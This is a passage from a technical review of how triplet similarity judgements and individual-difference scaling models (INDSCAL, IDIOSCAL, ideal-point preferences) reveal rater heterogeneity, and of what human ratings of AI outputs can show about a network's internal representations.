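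Pooling can even reverse a majority. In the next example, the anchor P is a polite two-line message. X is a rude two-line message, Y is a polite one-page letter and Z is a curt ten-page letter. Sixty per cent of the raters judge by length and 40 per cent by manners. The last column shows the rates under STE when it is fitted to only these three questions, each asked equally often.

| Which is more like P? | Length raters | Manners raters | Pool | Fitted map |
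| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X or Y | X | Y | 60% X | 42% X |
| X or Z | X | Z | 60% X | 78% X |
| Y or Z | Y | Y | 100% Y | 82% Y |

The map puts Y closer to P than X is, although most raters judge X to be closer. The fit orders the items by the average share of comparisons they win, which is 70 per cent for Y and 60 per cent for X. If the researcher removed Z, the map would put X closer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes the general result for preferences. When raters differ, even with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit converges to the *Borda rule*, which ranks options by such averages.

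### Averaged similarity ratings

Ashby, Maddox and Lee had already found a related problem with ratings. In *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* (1994), they report that a standard scaling model often fits averaged ratings very well even when it fits no individual's ratings. A good fit to the average is therefore not evidence that the model describes any individual rater.

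They suspect the cause is symmetry, which averaging tends to increase. If one person rates Poland as more similar to the USSR than the USSR is to Poland, and another does the reverse, the average may show no asymmetry. This mechanism probably matters less for triplets, because such asymmetry need not affect them. But pooled triplets can also fit a map that describes none of the raters, as the square of four replies shows.

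Lee and Pope (2003), in *Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling*, responded with a Bayesian analysis that rejects a map of averaged data if a significant share of people use different arrangements or if their judgements are very noisy. This protects against trusting a bad map, but a rejection alone doesn't show which of the two problems caused it.

Pooling people's judgements distorts a map less when they have more in common. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compares the similarity judgements of 16 people. All but two of the 120 correlations between pairs of people were significantly above zero, so an average would have captured a good deal of shared structure. But in a pooled map, one person's deliberate judgements would look like errors. That person reported arranging the objects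 by shape instead of by category, and their judgements resembled simple image-feature models more than they resembled the other people's judgements.

### What anonymous answers leave open

An answer is *anonymous* if the researcher doesn't know which other answers came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what such answers can show about a single question with two options. They record a choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1. Each rater has an average answer m, between −1 and +1, which is what the rater's answers would average if the question could be asked afresh many times. Three numbers then describe the pool:

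- μ, the average leaning, is the mean of m over all raters.
- τ, the lasting disagreement, is the variance of m between raters.
- α is the share of answers where the rater has no strict preference and picks at random because the form requires a choice.

Anonymous answers determine μ and nothing else. They are compatible with every combination of α and τ for which

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

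The limits hold because a rater who has no preference a fraction a of the time must have an average answer between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. Saravanan and colleagues show that every combination within the limits is possible by constructing a pool of raters for each one. In the simplest pool, all raters are alike, so τ is zero. In another, some raters always choose +1, some always choose −1 and the rest never have a preference, which makes τ as large as it can be. Mixing these two pools gives every value in between.

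The table shows four pools that all split evenly on whether B is more like A or C.

| Pool | τ | α | Two raters disagree | One rater gives a different answer the second time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers between A and C | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone finds A and C equally similar to B | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Half choose A and half choose C, each 80% of the time | 0.36 | 0 | 50% | 32% |
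| Half always choose A and half always choose C | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

If two pools have the same μ, any procedure that uses only anonymous answers will misidentify at least one of them at least half the time. The researcher's next step depends on which pool it is, because more answers help if individual people waver, but the researcher needs separate maps if people persistently differ from one another.

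Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from the rest. Two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while one rater gives two different answers with probability (1 − the mean of m²)/2. The difference between these two rates is

(mean of m² − μ²)/2 = τ/2.

In the pool where each half favours its own option 80 per cent of the time, the difference is 18 percentage points, which gives τ = 0.36. In the three-group example, two raters disagree on any one question 44 per cent of the time and nobody changes an answer, so τ is 0.89. Repeats don't distinguish wavering from ties, as the first two rows of the table show, but offering a "can't tell" option does.

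Saravanan and colleagues state their theorem for preferences, where raters choose the better of two AI responses. It should also hold for a single triplet question, because the proof requires only two possible answers and raters whose tendencies stay the same. This extension is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss similarity.

The theorem treats each question separately, but a map links many questions, and these links sometimes provide extra information. If each rater's dissimilarities are symmetric, the cycle in the three-group example rules out a pool of identical raters who usually pick the closer candidate. The square of four replies doesn't rule out such a pool.

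The formula also requires two independent answers from the same rater, and τ will look too large if raters repeat their answers from memory. Under the paper's guarantee, estimating τ for a single question to within 0.2 with 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 900 pairs of repeated answers and about 3,500 single ones. The guarantee is conservative, and about a hundred pairs would probably be enough for a question whose answers split nearly evenly, if μ is already well known.

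A researcher who only wants the average over a collection can spread the repeats across many questions. Asking 1,000 questions, each twice to one person and once to another, would estimate the average difference between the two disagreement rates to within about four percentage points.

### Repeated questions in practice

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, put triplet questions to 1,799 people. Each person got one anchor, such as a finch or Abraham Lincoln, and judged which of two other animals or politicians was more similar to it. Each person saw 36 pairs twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so most of them were not simply guessing.

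Marti and colleagues then grouped people by their answers, allowing for the inconsistency they had measured. They applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a sample has missed, and concluded that common concepts have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. This is good evidence that people differ in ways that last through a session. But all 72 questions came in one session, so memory may have made people look more consistent than they were, and some of the smaller variants may be noise.

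They also report an "intersubject reliability" of 50 per cent on average, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent, which they interpret as the chance that two people agree. It can't be the plain agreement rate, because two people picked at random from a pool agree on a two-way question at least half the time, however the pool splits, and some of the reported values are as low as 33 per cent. So these figures can't be used in the formula for τ.

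In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 40 raters judge the safety of an AI chatbot's replies in each of 990 conversations. For about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each got between 15 and 25 votes. With the usual three to five raters, many of these near-even splits would have looked like clear majorities.

Aroyo and colleagues repeated the study four months later, and 19 raters took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times. That is a low threshold, since the average rater gave about 10,000 answers in each round, but one rater had 3,199 contradictions. People may also have changed their minds in four months, so which differences count as lasting depends on how long the researcher waits before asking again.

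### Choices among three or more options

Researchers can also learn more from each rater by offering more than two options per question. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study raters who score each AI response by a weighted sum of its features. The weights differ between raters, and the aim is to find their distribution. If half the raters have certain weights and the other half have the exact opposite, every question with two options splits 50:50. If each rater answers only one such question, researchers can't detect the two groups, even with infinitely many raters.

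A choice among three options can distinguish raters who disagree about humour from raters who don't care about it. Suppose three responses score −1, 0 and 1 on humour, and half of the raters give humour a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. Under the softmax rule, 87 per cent of the raters who like humour pick the funniest response, 12 per cent pick the middle one and 2 per cent pick the least funny. The other half do the reverse, so the whole pool splits 44:12:44. Raters who didn't care about humour would pick each response equally often. Pairwise choices can't distinguish the two pools, because both would split 50:50 on every pair.

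Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from economics, which Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*. One choice among three or more options from each rater determines the whole distribution of weights, as long as

- the features are known and vary enough between questions,
- the weights are unrelated to which questions a rater gets, and
- extremely large weights are rare enough.

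Three-way choices brought a modest practical gain over two-way choices in a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, which used three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. Their algorithm sorted raters into groups while training a separate language model for each group. With one two-way choice per rater, the best models for the two opposed personalities predicted 52 and 55 per cent of their preferences. With three-way choices, they predicted 58 per cent for both. Models trained on large amounts of correctly labelled data reached 76 and 77 per cent.

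This result is harder to apply to similarity than the theorem about single questions. An odd-one-out judgement is a choice among three pairs, but in the three-group example the judgements split evenly, as they would if raters were guessing. More varied items might reveal the groups. The result also requires known features, whereas ordinal embedding has to estimate the coordinates from the answers. So it is unclear whether one odd-one-out judgement per rater could reveal a mixture of rater spaces.

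Many varied two-way answers from the same rater also determine that rater's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. This works only if researchers record which answers came from the same person.

### The noise ceiling for THINGS

When people judged the same three THINGS photographs, a person's choice matched the most common choice among the others 67.8 per cent of the time. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, calculated this from 1,000 sets of three photographs, each judged by 30 people. They compared each person's choice with the most common choice among the other 29.

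Hebart and colleagues calculated their ceiling of 68 to 69 per cent by averaging the share of people who made the most common choice. This slightly overestimates the ceiling because each person's choice helps determine which one is the most common.

The ceiling applies only to predictors that don't know who is answering. If every rater had the same preferred choice and made it 67.8 per cent of the time, no model could predict individual answers more accurately than that. If every rater were perfectly consistent but about a third of them disagreed with the majority on each set, the ceiling would be the same, yet a separate model for each person could in principle be right every time. The 66-dimensional model would come close to the ceiling in either case, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it describes individual people.

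Raters can split evenly on a triplet question even when each of them answers reliably, for example if two attend to colour and two to grain. Researchers sometimes read such disagreement as noise without checking. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports four answers to each question and concludes that people were "at chance" on the 17 per cent of questions where the answers split two against two.

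Hebart and colleagues collected repeated judgements from the same people and found a consistency of 86.3 per cent. The formula with τ/2 doesn't apply directly, because each judgement has three possible outcomes, but the same reasoning gives a version for three. The rate at which raters agree with themselves, minus the rate at which they agree with one another, equals the variance between raters in the probability of each choice, summed over the three choices.

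The 67.8 per cent figure measures agreement with the majority, not agreement between two raters. Two raters picked at random agree between 51 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on how the disagreement is distributed over the sets. If 86.3 per cent is the share of repeats on which people made the same choice, people agree with themselves 18 to 35 percentage points more often than with each other. Lasting differences between raters would then account for 58 to 72 per cent of all their disagreement.

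The figure of 86.3 per cent is probably too high, because people saw each repeat after only 16 to 20 other sets and may have remembered their choices. Hebart and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound, but they still expect that models of individual raters could explain much more of the data. Memory could be a bigger problem with AI replies, since a limerick about a boiler is probably easier to remember than three photographs seen for a few seconds.

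## Models that give each rater a separate distance

In the example with three groups of raters, a separate line for each group predicted every answer. A researcher who records who gave each answer could also fit a separate map for each rater, but by the rule of thumb, a three-dimensional map of 100 AI replies takes one rater about 22 hours. The usual compromise is to fit one map for all raters and give each rater a separate way of measuring distance on it.

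### From shared axes to separate maps

The best-known method of this kind is *INDSCAL* (individual differences scaling), which Carroll and Chang (1970) introduced in *Analysis of individual differences in multidimensional scaling*. Item i has a coordinate xᵢₜ on axis t of the shared map, and rater r has a weight wᵣₜ of zero or more for that axis. The rater's squared distance between items i and j is

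Σₜ wᵣₜ (xᵢₜ − xⱼₜ)².

This is the ordinary squared distance after stretching each axis by √wᵣₜ. A rater with a weight of zero on an axis ignores it. In the three-group example, the shared axes could be length, formality and humour, and each group would have a weight of 1 on its own quality and 0 on the other two.

In a commentary for the Psychometric Society, Willem Heiser credits the model itself to Horan, who submitted it for publication in 1964 and died in a road accident before finishing a PhD. Carroll and Chang added a new way to fit it. Their program first converts each rater's dissimilarities into inner products, which under the model equal

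Σₜ wᵣₜ xᵢₜ xⱼₜ.

The program then treats the two coordinates in this formula as if they came from different lists. This gives three sets of unknowns, the two lists and the weights. When any two are fixed, linear regression gives the third. The program cycles through the three regressions until the estimates stop changing.

This procedure needs numerical dissimilarities. Takane, Young and de Leeuw (1977), in *Nonmetric Individual Differences Multidimensional Scaling*, fitted the same model to data that only rank the dissimilarities and may have missing values. Their program works much like Kruskal's but also adjusts the weights. With triplets, a researcher can put the weighted distance directly into STE's link function.

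Carroll and Chang relaxed the model in 1972 with *IDIOSCAL*, which gives each rater r a matrix Aᵣ and uses the squared distance ‖Aᵣ(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖². The matrix can rotate the map before stretching it, so one rater could judge by formality and length separately while another judges by their sum, the apparent effort behind a reply.

Zhang, Maji and Tomioka (2015), in *Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons*, use nearly the same formula for *views*. A view is an aspect that the researcher tells people to compare, such as a bird's beak or wing. View t has a matrix Mₜ, and the squared distance is

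(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Mₜ (xᵢ − xⱼ).

This is IDIOSCAL's formula with Mₜ in place of AᵣᵀAᵣ. The difference is a penalty that favours low-rank matrices, so each view tends to use only a few directions of the shared map.

The most flexible models fit several maps that share no coordinates. Amid and Ukkonen's multiview triplet embedding (2015) does this for triplets that don't record which quality the rater had in mind. *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons* (2023) explains that each map corresponds to one hidden attribute. Unlike the 2015 method, the 2023 method takes account of who answered and can place new items, which it does by computing an image's position on each map from the image itself.

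The table compares the models for 100 replies, three dimensions and 50 raters. It assumes one map per rater in the last row.

| Model | Squared distance for rater r | Numbers to estimate | What complete answers leave free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INDSCAL | Σₜ wᵣₜ (xᵢₜ − xⱼₜ)² | 450 | Order, direction and length of the axes, if raters' weights differ enough |
| IDIOSCAL and low-rank views | ‖Aᵣ(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² | 600 at most | Any stretching, shearing or rotation of the shared map |
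| Separate maps | ‖yᵣᵢ − yᵣⱼ‖² | 15,000 | Rotation, reflection and size of every map |

All the models also leave the position of the maps undetermined. IDIOSCAL's shared map is so loosely determined because any invertible linear transformation of it can be undone inside every Aᵣ. Each rater's distances stay the same, so they are still meaningful, but the shape of the shared map is not meaningful by itself.

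The differences between the models in the table shrink if the shared map can have more dimensions. With 150 axes, INDSCAL could give each of the 50 raters three axes that no other rater uses, which would be equivalent to 50 separate maps. A good fit in many dimensions therefore doesn't show that the raters have anything in common.

### How differences between raters fix the axes

One rater's triplets fit equally well after any rotation of the axes, but INDSCAL can determine the axes without assuming that weights are sparse or coordinates are non-negative. The four replies that differ in formality and length are the casual text at (0, 0), the formal note at (2, 0), the casual ramble at (0, 2) and the formal letter at (2, 2). The first rater gives both qualities a weight of 1, and the second gives formality a weight of 4 and length a weight of 1. The last column shows the squared distances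 for any weights a and b on axes rotated by 45 degrees.

| Pair | First rater | Second rater | Rotated axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text–note | 4 | 16 | 2a + 2b |
| Text–ramble | 4 | 4 | 2a + 2b |
| Text–letter | 8 | 20 | 8a |
| Note–ramble | 8 | 20 | 8b |

With a = b = 1, the rotated axes reproduce the first rater's distances exactly. They can't reproduce the second rater's, because they always put the note and the ramble equally far from the text, and the second rater finds the ramble much closer. A single triplet question is therefore enough to distinguish the two sets of axes.

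Heiser (2016) explains this uniqueness with the *principle of parallel proportional profiles*. When the weight on a true axis changes between raters, all differences along that axis grow or shrink by the same factor. A rotated axis mixes two true axes, so if their weights change by different factors, differences along the rotated axis do not all change by the same factor.

The method fails if all raters' weights are proportional. Suppose everyone gives formality four times as much weight as length. Stretching the formality axis by a factor of two makes each rater's two weights equal, and the axes can then rotate freely. If raters differ in how much they care about humour but all weigh formality against length in the same ratio, their answers determine the humour axis, but the other two can still rotate into each other. Differences in carefulness don't help, because under STE, multiplying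 all of a rater's weights by the same number only changes how often the rater makes mistakes.

Even when the axes are unique, a single weight means little, because doubling every coordinate on an axis and dividing every rater's weight on it by four changes no distance. In the example, a researcher can conclude that the second rater cares more about formality, relative to length, than the first does, but not that the first cares about both equally.

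Unique axes also need not be the ones people use. By a standard result in linear algebra, any two raters who fit IDIOSCAL also fit INDSCAL exactly, provided that neither ignores any direction. The program would therefore return definite axes for two raters even if one judged by effort and the other by length. A third rater may not fit those axes, so a good fit is evidence for shared axes only if the data come from at least three raters. Takane and colleagues call the axes "unrotatable", but they also warn that the weighted model doesn't suit every kind of individual difference.

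### What sharing a map saves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a shared map reduces the number of answers needed. They compared joint fitting with fitting a separate map for each view and with fitting one map to all views pooled. In one test, they projected 200 artificial items from ten dimensions onto six random subspaces of two to seven dimensions, and each projection served as a view. Joint fitting predicted new triplets best and pooling did worst. In another test, the views were sets of landmarks on photographs of aeroplanes, such as nose and wing tips. These views were strongly correlated, and pooling did better than separate maps and only slightly worse than joint fitting.

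Their test with human answers used 200 bird species. Online workers compared whole birds or one of five cropped parts, which gave about 100,000 triplets for the whole birds and 4,000 to 7,000 for each part. In ten dimensions, six separate maps have 12,000 coordinates, whereas a shared map has 2,000, plus 330 numbers for the six views. Fitting the views jointly gave lower error than fitting them separately when triplets were scarce. When the researchers treated one body part as a new view and had 3,000 triplets from each of the others, joint fitting helped until the new view had about 700 triplets of its own.

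The result probably carries over from views to raters because the formula is the same. But the researchers knew which view each worker was using, whereas a rater may switch between qualities without telling anyone.

### Preferences and the ideal point

AI companies have much more data on which of two replies people prefer than on which of two replies is more like a third. The *ideal-point model* treats a preference as a triplet with a hidden anchor. Each user has an ideal point u, which represents the reply they would like best, and prefers x to x′ if x is closer to u.

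Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, studied what such preferences reveal about the distance itself. In their setting, the items' coordinates are already known, for example from an AI model, and all users share the squared distance

(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)

with an unknown matrix M. Only the ideal points are personal. The researchers proved that if each user makes d or fewer comparisons, where d is the number of coordinates, the answers generally reveal nothing at all about M. This holds even with infinitely many users, and even if users could report exactly how much closer one item is than the other.

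The four replies show why. Let a be the shared weight of formality and b the shared weight of length, and let a user have the ideal point (u₁, u₂). The user compares the note with the ramble and then the letter with the text, and reports the exact difference in squared distance each time, s₁ and s₂. Working out the distances gives

a(1 − u₁) = (s₁ + s₂)/8 and b(1 − u₂) = (s₂ − s₁)/8.

For any positive a and b, some ideal point satisfies both equations. The user may care a lot about formality and want a moderately formal reply, or care little about it and want an extremely formal one. A second user adds two more equations but also two unknowns.

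In general, each comparison gives one equation and each user adds d unknown coordinates, so some ideal point can always explain a user's first d answers. Only further answers from the same user can give information about the shared distance. Canal and colleagues had already shown that a number of comparisons per user proportional to d is enough if there are many users. With coordinates from an AI model, d can easily exceed 1,000, which is too many questions for most people.

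Using items that lie in many small subspaces avoids the limit. If a set of replies differs in only r independent ways, a user's answers about that set depend on only r unknown coordinates, even if the ideal reply lies outside the set's subspace. Slightly more than r comparisons per user can then reveal the distance within the set, and combining enough such sets gives the whole matrix. In two dimensions, three lines are enough, such as one set of replies that vary only in formality, one that vary only in length, and one in which both increase together. Ten dimensions require at least 55 lines.

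Wang and colleagues simulated a ten-dimensional space with 80 lines and noisy yes-or-no answers. With many users, two comparisons per user were enough for good results. Recovery also worked when the items lay close to the lines instead of exactly on them, but it can fail as they scatter further. A researcher studying an AI model could create sets of items near a line by asking for several versions of a reply that differ in one respect, although other qualities may change too.

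The limit doesn't apply to similarity triplets about known items, because the anchor is known and the first d answers aren't used up in locating an ideal point. This is a good reason to collect at least some triplets if the aim is to learn a distance and not just to predict preferences.

### Which model fits real raters

Until recently, nobody had compared these models on thousands of people who each gave few answers. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, did so with ten public datasets and about 20,000 raters. The study places each item in an eight-dimensional space that everyone shares. A neural network takes some of a person's judgements and summarizes them in four numbers, and further networks turn these numbers into that person's way of judging. Higashi compared four versions, each with more freedom than the last:

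1. Everyone judges in the same way.
2. Each person has positive weights on the shared axes, as in INDSCAL.
3. Each person has a linear transformation, as in IDIOSCAL.
4. Each person also has a separate adjustment for every item.

Higashi trained the networks on nine tenths of the raters and tested them on the other tenth. For each rater in the test group, the program estimated the four numbers from some of that rater's judgements and then predicted the remaining judgements.

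The table shows how much the second version gained over the first, and the third over the second. The gains are in the share of correct predictions for the odd-one-out tasks and in correlation for the others. An asterisk marks gains that were not statistically significant.

| Dataset | Task | Raters tested | Gain from personal weights | Further gain from a linear transformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
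| AVFS, 56 faces | Odd one out | 504 | 0.061 | −0.009 |
| AVFS, 4,921 faces | Odd one out | 1,283 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| FaceSim3D, still faces | Odd one out | 1,219 | 0.007 | −0.003 |
| FaceSim3D, moving faces | Odd one out | 1,053 | 0.009 | −0.005 |
| Xu, 96 faces of three races | Arrange on a screen | 1,682 | 0.039 | 0.002* |
| Xu, 100 White faces | Arrange on a screen | 1,751 | 0.001* | 0.018 |
| London Set | Rate attractiveness | 2,501 | 0.033 | 0.001* |
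| SCUT-FBP5500 | Rate attractiveness | 60 | 0.001* | 0.006 |
| LAPIS | Rate artworks | 551 | 0.123 | 0.021 |
| EVA | Rate photographs | 175 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| AADB | Rate photographs | 55 | 0.029 | 0.003* |
| Jester | Rate jokes | 5,517 | 0.056 | 0.004 |

### Face similarity

The odd-one-out results matter most for ordinal embedding. In the set of 56 faces, fitting personal weights to 20 judgements from a new person raised accuracy from 58.8 to 65.0 per cent, where chance is 33 per cent. Using a linear transformation instead made the predictions slightly worse. A linear transformation can do everything that weights can, so the loss must come from having more to estimate. The result therefore doesn't rule out that people differ in more complicated ways. But in the larger set of faces, with an average of 243 judgements per person, the transformation added only 0.3 percentage points, so personal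 weights seem to be enough for practical purposes.

The gain varied widely. It was below one point in FaceSim3D, where 98 per cent of the raters were White and the photographs came from a controlled set. Higashi attributes the small gain to this uniformity. When one map works almost as well as personal weights, the result may therefore be specific to the sample and not true of people in general.

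A further test used 1,000 sets of three faces that 24 people had each judged. The majority vote of the others matched a person's choice 62.5 per cent of the time. Higashi also estimated personal weights from about 130 of the person's judgements of other faces, and these predicted the choice 64.2 per cent of the time. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it supports the point that a noise ceiling based on other people's answers doesn't limit a model that takes account of who is answering.

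In the AVFS data, a rater's four weights hardly predicted their gender, age or region of ancestry, so fitting one map per demographic group would miss most of the differences between raters. The weights were also only partly stable over time. In the arrangements of 96 faces, estimates from two parts of the same session agreed fairly well (an intraclass correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation with a session on a later day was 0.49.

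Item-by-item adjustments didn't generalize to new faces. In the London Set, they reduced the correlation for unseen faces from 0.44 to 0.20. The main exception to the pattern for faces is the set of 100 White faces, where weights didn't help and only a linear transformation did. People's arrangements in that experiment were unreliable, and simulations with equally unreliable raters did not show what kind of difference caused the result.

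### Opposite tastes in art

Personal weights improved predictions most for artworks, where a linear transformation improved them further. Raters differed mainly in how they valued abstract art compared with figurative art. Most people rated figurative works higher, but 28 per cent rated abstract works higher. The weights formed a single broad hump that extended past zero, rather than two separate groups.

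A program restricted to positive weights can still represent such reversals by learning two copies of an axis that point in opposite directions, so a small further gain doesn't show that nobody reverses an axis. Higashi therefore also estimated each rater's weights directly from their ratings. The estimates confirmed the reversals for artworks but showed no statistically detectable ones for the two sets of attractiveness ratings.

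The number of people who reverse the axis depends on the group of raters. When 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks, personal weights gained only 0.028 and the linear transformation only 0.007 more. Weights still gained at least 0.093 when the original dataset was reduced to a similar size, so sample size doesn't explain the difference, though culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale might. The students who reversed an axis for art were no more likely to do so for fashion or landscapes, so reversing an axis wasn't a personal trait.

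These reversals concern how much people like artworks and don't imply that people disagree about which artworks are alike. Reversing an axis doesn't change any distances. Someone who loves abstract art and someone who hates it can answer every triplet the same way, because both see that two abstract paintings have something in common. The results for art therefore aren't evidence that modelling similarity judgements requires more than positive weights. None of the ten datasets contains similarity judgements of artworks or texts.

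The study is also weaker more generally because Higashi formulated the four versions after analysing the first dataset and did not preregister the analysis. The result for faces has since held up in several datasets, but the order from faces through photographs to artworks is based on few datasets, and the two sets of photographs gave different results.

### Personalizing an existing similarity model

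A researcher can also skip fitting a shared map and start from an existing AI model. DreamSim, which was trained to predict how similar people in general find two images, describes each image with 1,792 numbers. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted DreamSim to each of eight people, as a step towards better models of each person's brain activity. Each person had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 photographs so that similar ones were close together.

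The researchers left DreamSim unchanged and gave each person one weight for each number in its description of an image. If eᵢ is the description of image i and w is the person's list of weights, the personalized similarity of images i and j is the cosine similarity between w ⊙ eᵢ and w ⊙ eⱼ, where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The formula depends only on the square of each weight, so the sign makes no difference. The method applies INDSCAL's idea to cosine similarity, with axes that come from DreamSim instead of from the raters.

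Eighty images give 3,160 pairs, which is not many for estimating 1,792 weights, so a penalty keeps the weights close to 1. On the 20 images left out of the fitting, the correlation with a person's own judgements rose for all eight people, from an average of 0.245 to 0.314. Part of this gain may come from adapting DreamSim to the photographs or the task, which would help predict anyone's judgements. Testing each person's weights on the other seven people's judgements would show how large that part is.

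Some evidence suggests that the weights also captured personal differences. Among the 28 pairs of people, those with more similar judgements tended to have more similar personalized models, with a correlation of 0.77. But a correlation of 0.314 with a person's own judgements leaves most of the variation unexplained, and Chong and colleagues say their approach is limited by how well DreamSim stands in for human judgement. If a person judges by something that DreamSim's 1,792 numbers don't capture, reweighting them can't recover it.

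## What human judgements of outputs reveal about the model behind them

A map fitted to human answers describes the raters, even if it gives each of them separate weights. Reading it as a picture of the model that produced the outputs takes three further premises:

1. The outputs preserve the distinctions in the model's activations, so that distant internal states lead to clearly different outputs.
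2. Raters notice those differences.
3. Raters give the differences the same relative importance as the model does.

If raters reliably tell a model's limericks from its letters, the model can write both, and its activations must differ at some point while it does so. But this doesn't show how far apart limericks and letters are in the model space. The activations may not even differ when the model starts writing, because language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two very different replies can begin from the same internal state.

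### Identical replies from different networks

Suppose a network has one internal unit that tracks formality and another that tracks length. Their values are (0, 0) for a casual text, (2, 0) for a formal note, (0, 3) for a casual ramble and (2, 3) for a formal letter. A second network is a copy of the first, except that everything feeding into the formality unit is ten times as strong and everything leaving it is ten times as weak. If the units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, as they do in many networks, the two changes cancel exactly. Both networks then produce identical replies when sampled with the same random draws.

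| Reply | Distance from the casual text, first network | Distance from the casual text, second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal note | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Casual ramble | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Formal letter | 3.6 | 20.2 |

The text is closer to the note in the first network and closer to the ramble in the second. Four of the twelve triplets about these replies have opposite answers in the two networks. Raters see the same replies either way and give the same answers, so collecting more answers can't show which network produced the replies.

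Some internal distinctions may never affect the output. A third network could have a unit that tracks whether the prompt contains a postcode but has no effect on the words the network writes. This unit would add internal distance between replies that look the same to every rater.

Researchers can partly test the first two premises using items made by a program with known settings. In experiments by Künstle and colleagues, some observers' judgements seemed to need fewer dimensions than the program had settings, and other observers' judgements seemed to need more. An AI model has far more internal variables than such a program, and nobody chose them to be visible to people.

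### Distinctions that people don't recognise

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognise what image networks distinguish. They ran 22,248 THINGS photographs through 162 networks and calculated how similar the photographs were in each network's second-to-last layer. They then split each network's table of similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks.

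Crowdworkers judged 1,059 of these dimensions. For each one, they saw the 64 photographs with the highest weights and said whether these shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78 per cent of the dimensions that recurred least and for 4 per cent of those that recurred most. Yet the dimensions that recurred least contributed just as much to their own networks' similarities. Across all the dimensions, the correlation between recurrence and contribution was 0.01.

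People therefore seem to miss much of what an image network distinguishes, even when they see 64 examples together, and a triplet shows only three items. Some of the unrecognisable dimensions may be products of the method, though. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate features that a network stores on top of one another, so a dimension that seems meaningless could be a mixture of meaningful ones. The networks also only processed photographs, and a model trained to write for people might have a larger share of distinctions that people can see.

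People's choices may also depend slightly on qualities they can't name. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of human odd-one-out choices on average. The other half predicted 37 per cent, and random guessing would get 33 per cent right.

### Triplets computed from activations

Testing the third premise requires a way to compare the properties that shape a network's representations with those that shape people's judgements. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) gave a network the odd-one-out task that people had done for THINGS. They ran 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects through VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For any three photographs, they calculated the dot product of each pair's activations in the second-to-last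 layer. They treated the pair with the highest dot product as the most similar, and the third photograph as the odd one out.

They computed 20 million of the network's choices in this way, then fitted sparse, non-negative dimensions to these and, separately, to 4.7 million human choices. The fits produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is food. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias towards appearance. Two experts classified the dimensions, and an independent analysis of text descriptions gave a similar pattern.

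The third premise therefore fails for these networks, which give more weight to appearance than people do. Network and human dimensions with similar names can also differ. Tests with altered or generated images largely confirmed the labels people had given the network's dimensions, but a direct comparison showed that these dimensions only approximated the human ones.

The space measured here represents one layer under one measure of similarity. The 70 dimensions capture 84 per cent of the variation in similarity between images. The triplets add no information to the activations, but they put the data from the network and from people into the same format.

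### Recovering a known source

A researcher can drop the third premise by letting a program reweight a network's features before comparing them with human answers. If the reweighted network predicts the answers very well, it is tempting to conclude that people and the network represent things alike. Avitan and Golan tested this inference on simulated raters whose internal space they knew:

1. Take 20 image networks. For each, find a matrix W that transforms its activations so that their inner products best predict about 4.5 million THINGS choices.
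2. Let one of the transformed networks play the rater. It answers new odd-one-out questions with as much random variation as people show.
3. Fit a new W for each of the 20 original networks to these simulated answers, starting from scratch.
4. Test all 20 on photographs that played no part in the fitting. The true source should predict best.

Each network served as the rater in 30 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes, for a total of 10,800 simulations. Guessing would identify the source network 5 per cent of the time.

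| Triplets for fitting | Candidate networks | True source predicted best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few thousand | 20 | Under 20% of runs |
| 100,000 | 20 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | Under 80% |
| 4.2 million | 30 | About 70% |

These conditions were unusually favourable because one of the candidates had produced the answers, whereas no candidate network is the source of human answers. The exact percentages depend on the set of networks, but Avitan and Golan expect errors to be common in other sets of this size and more common in larger ones.

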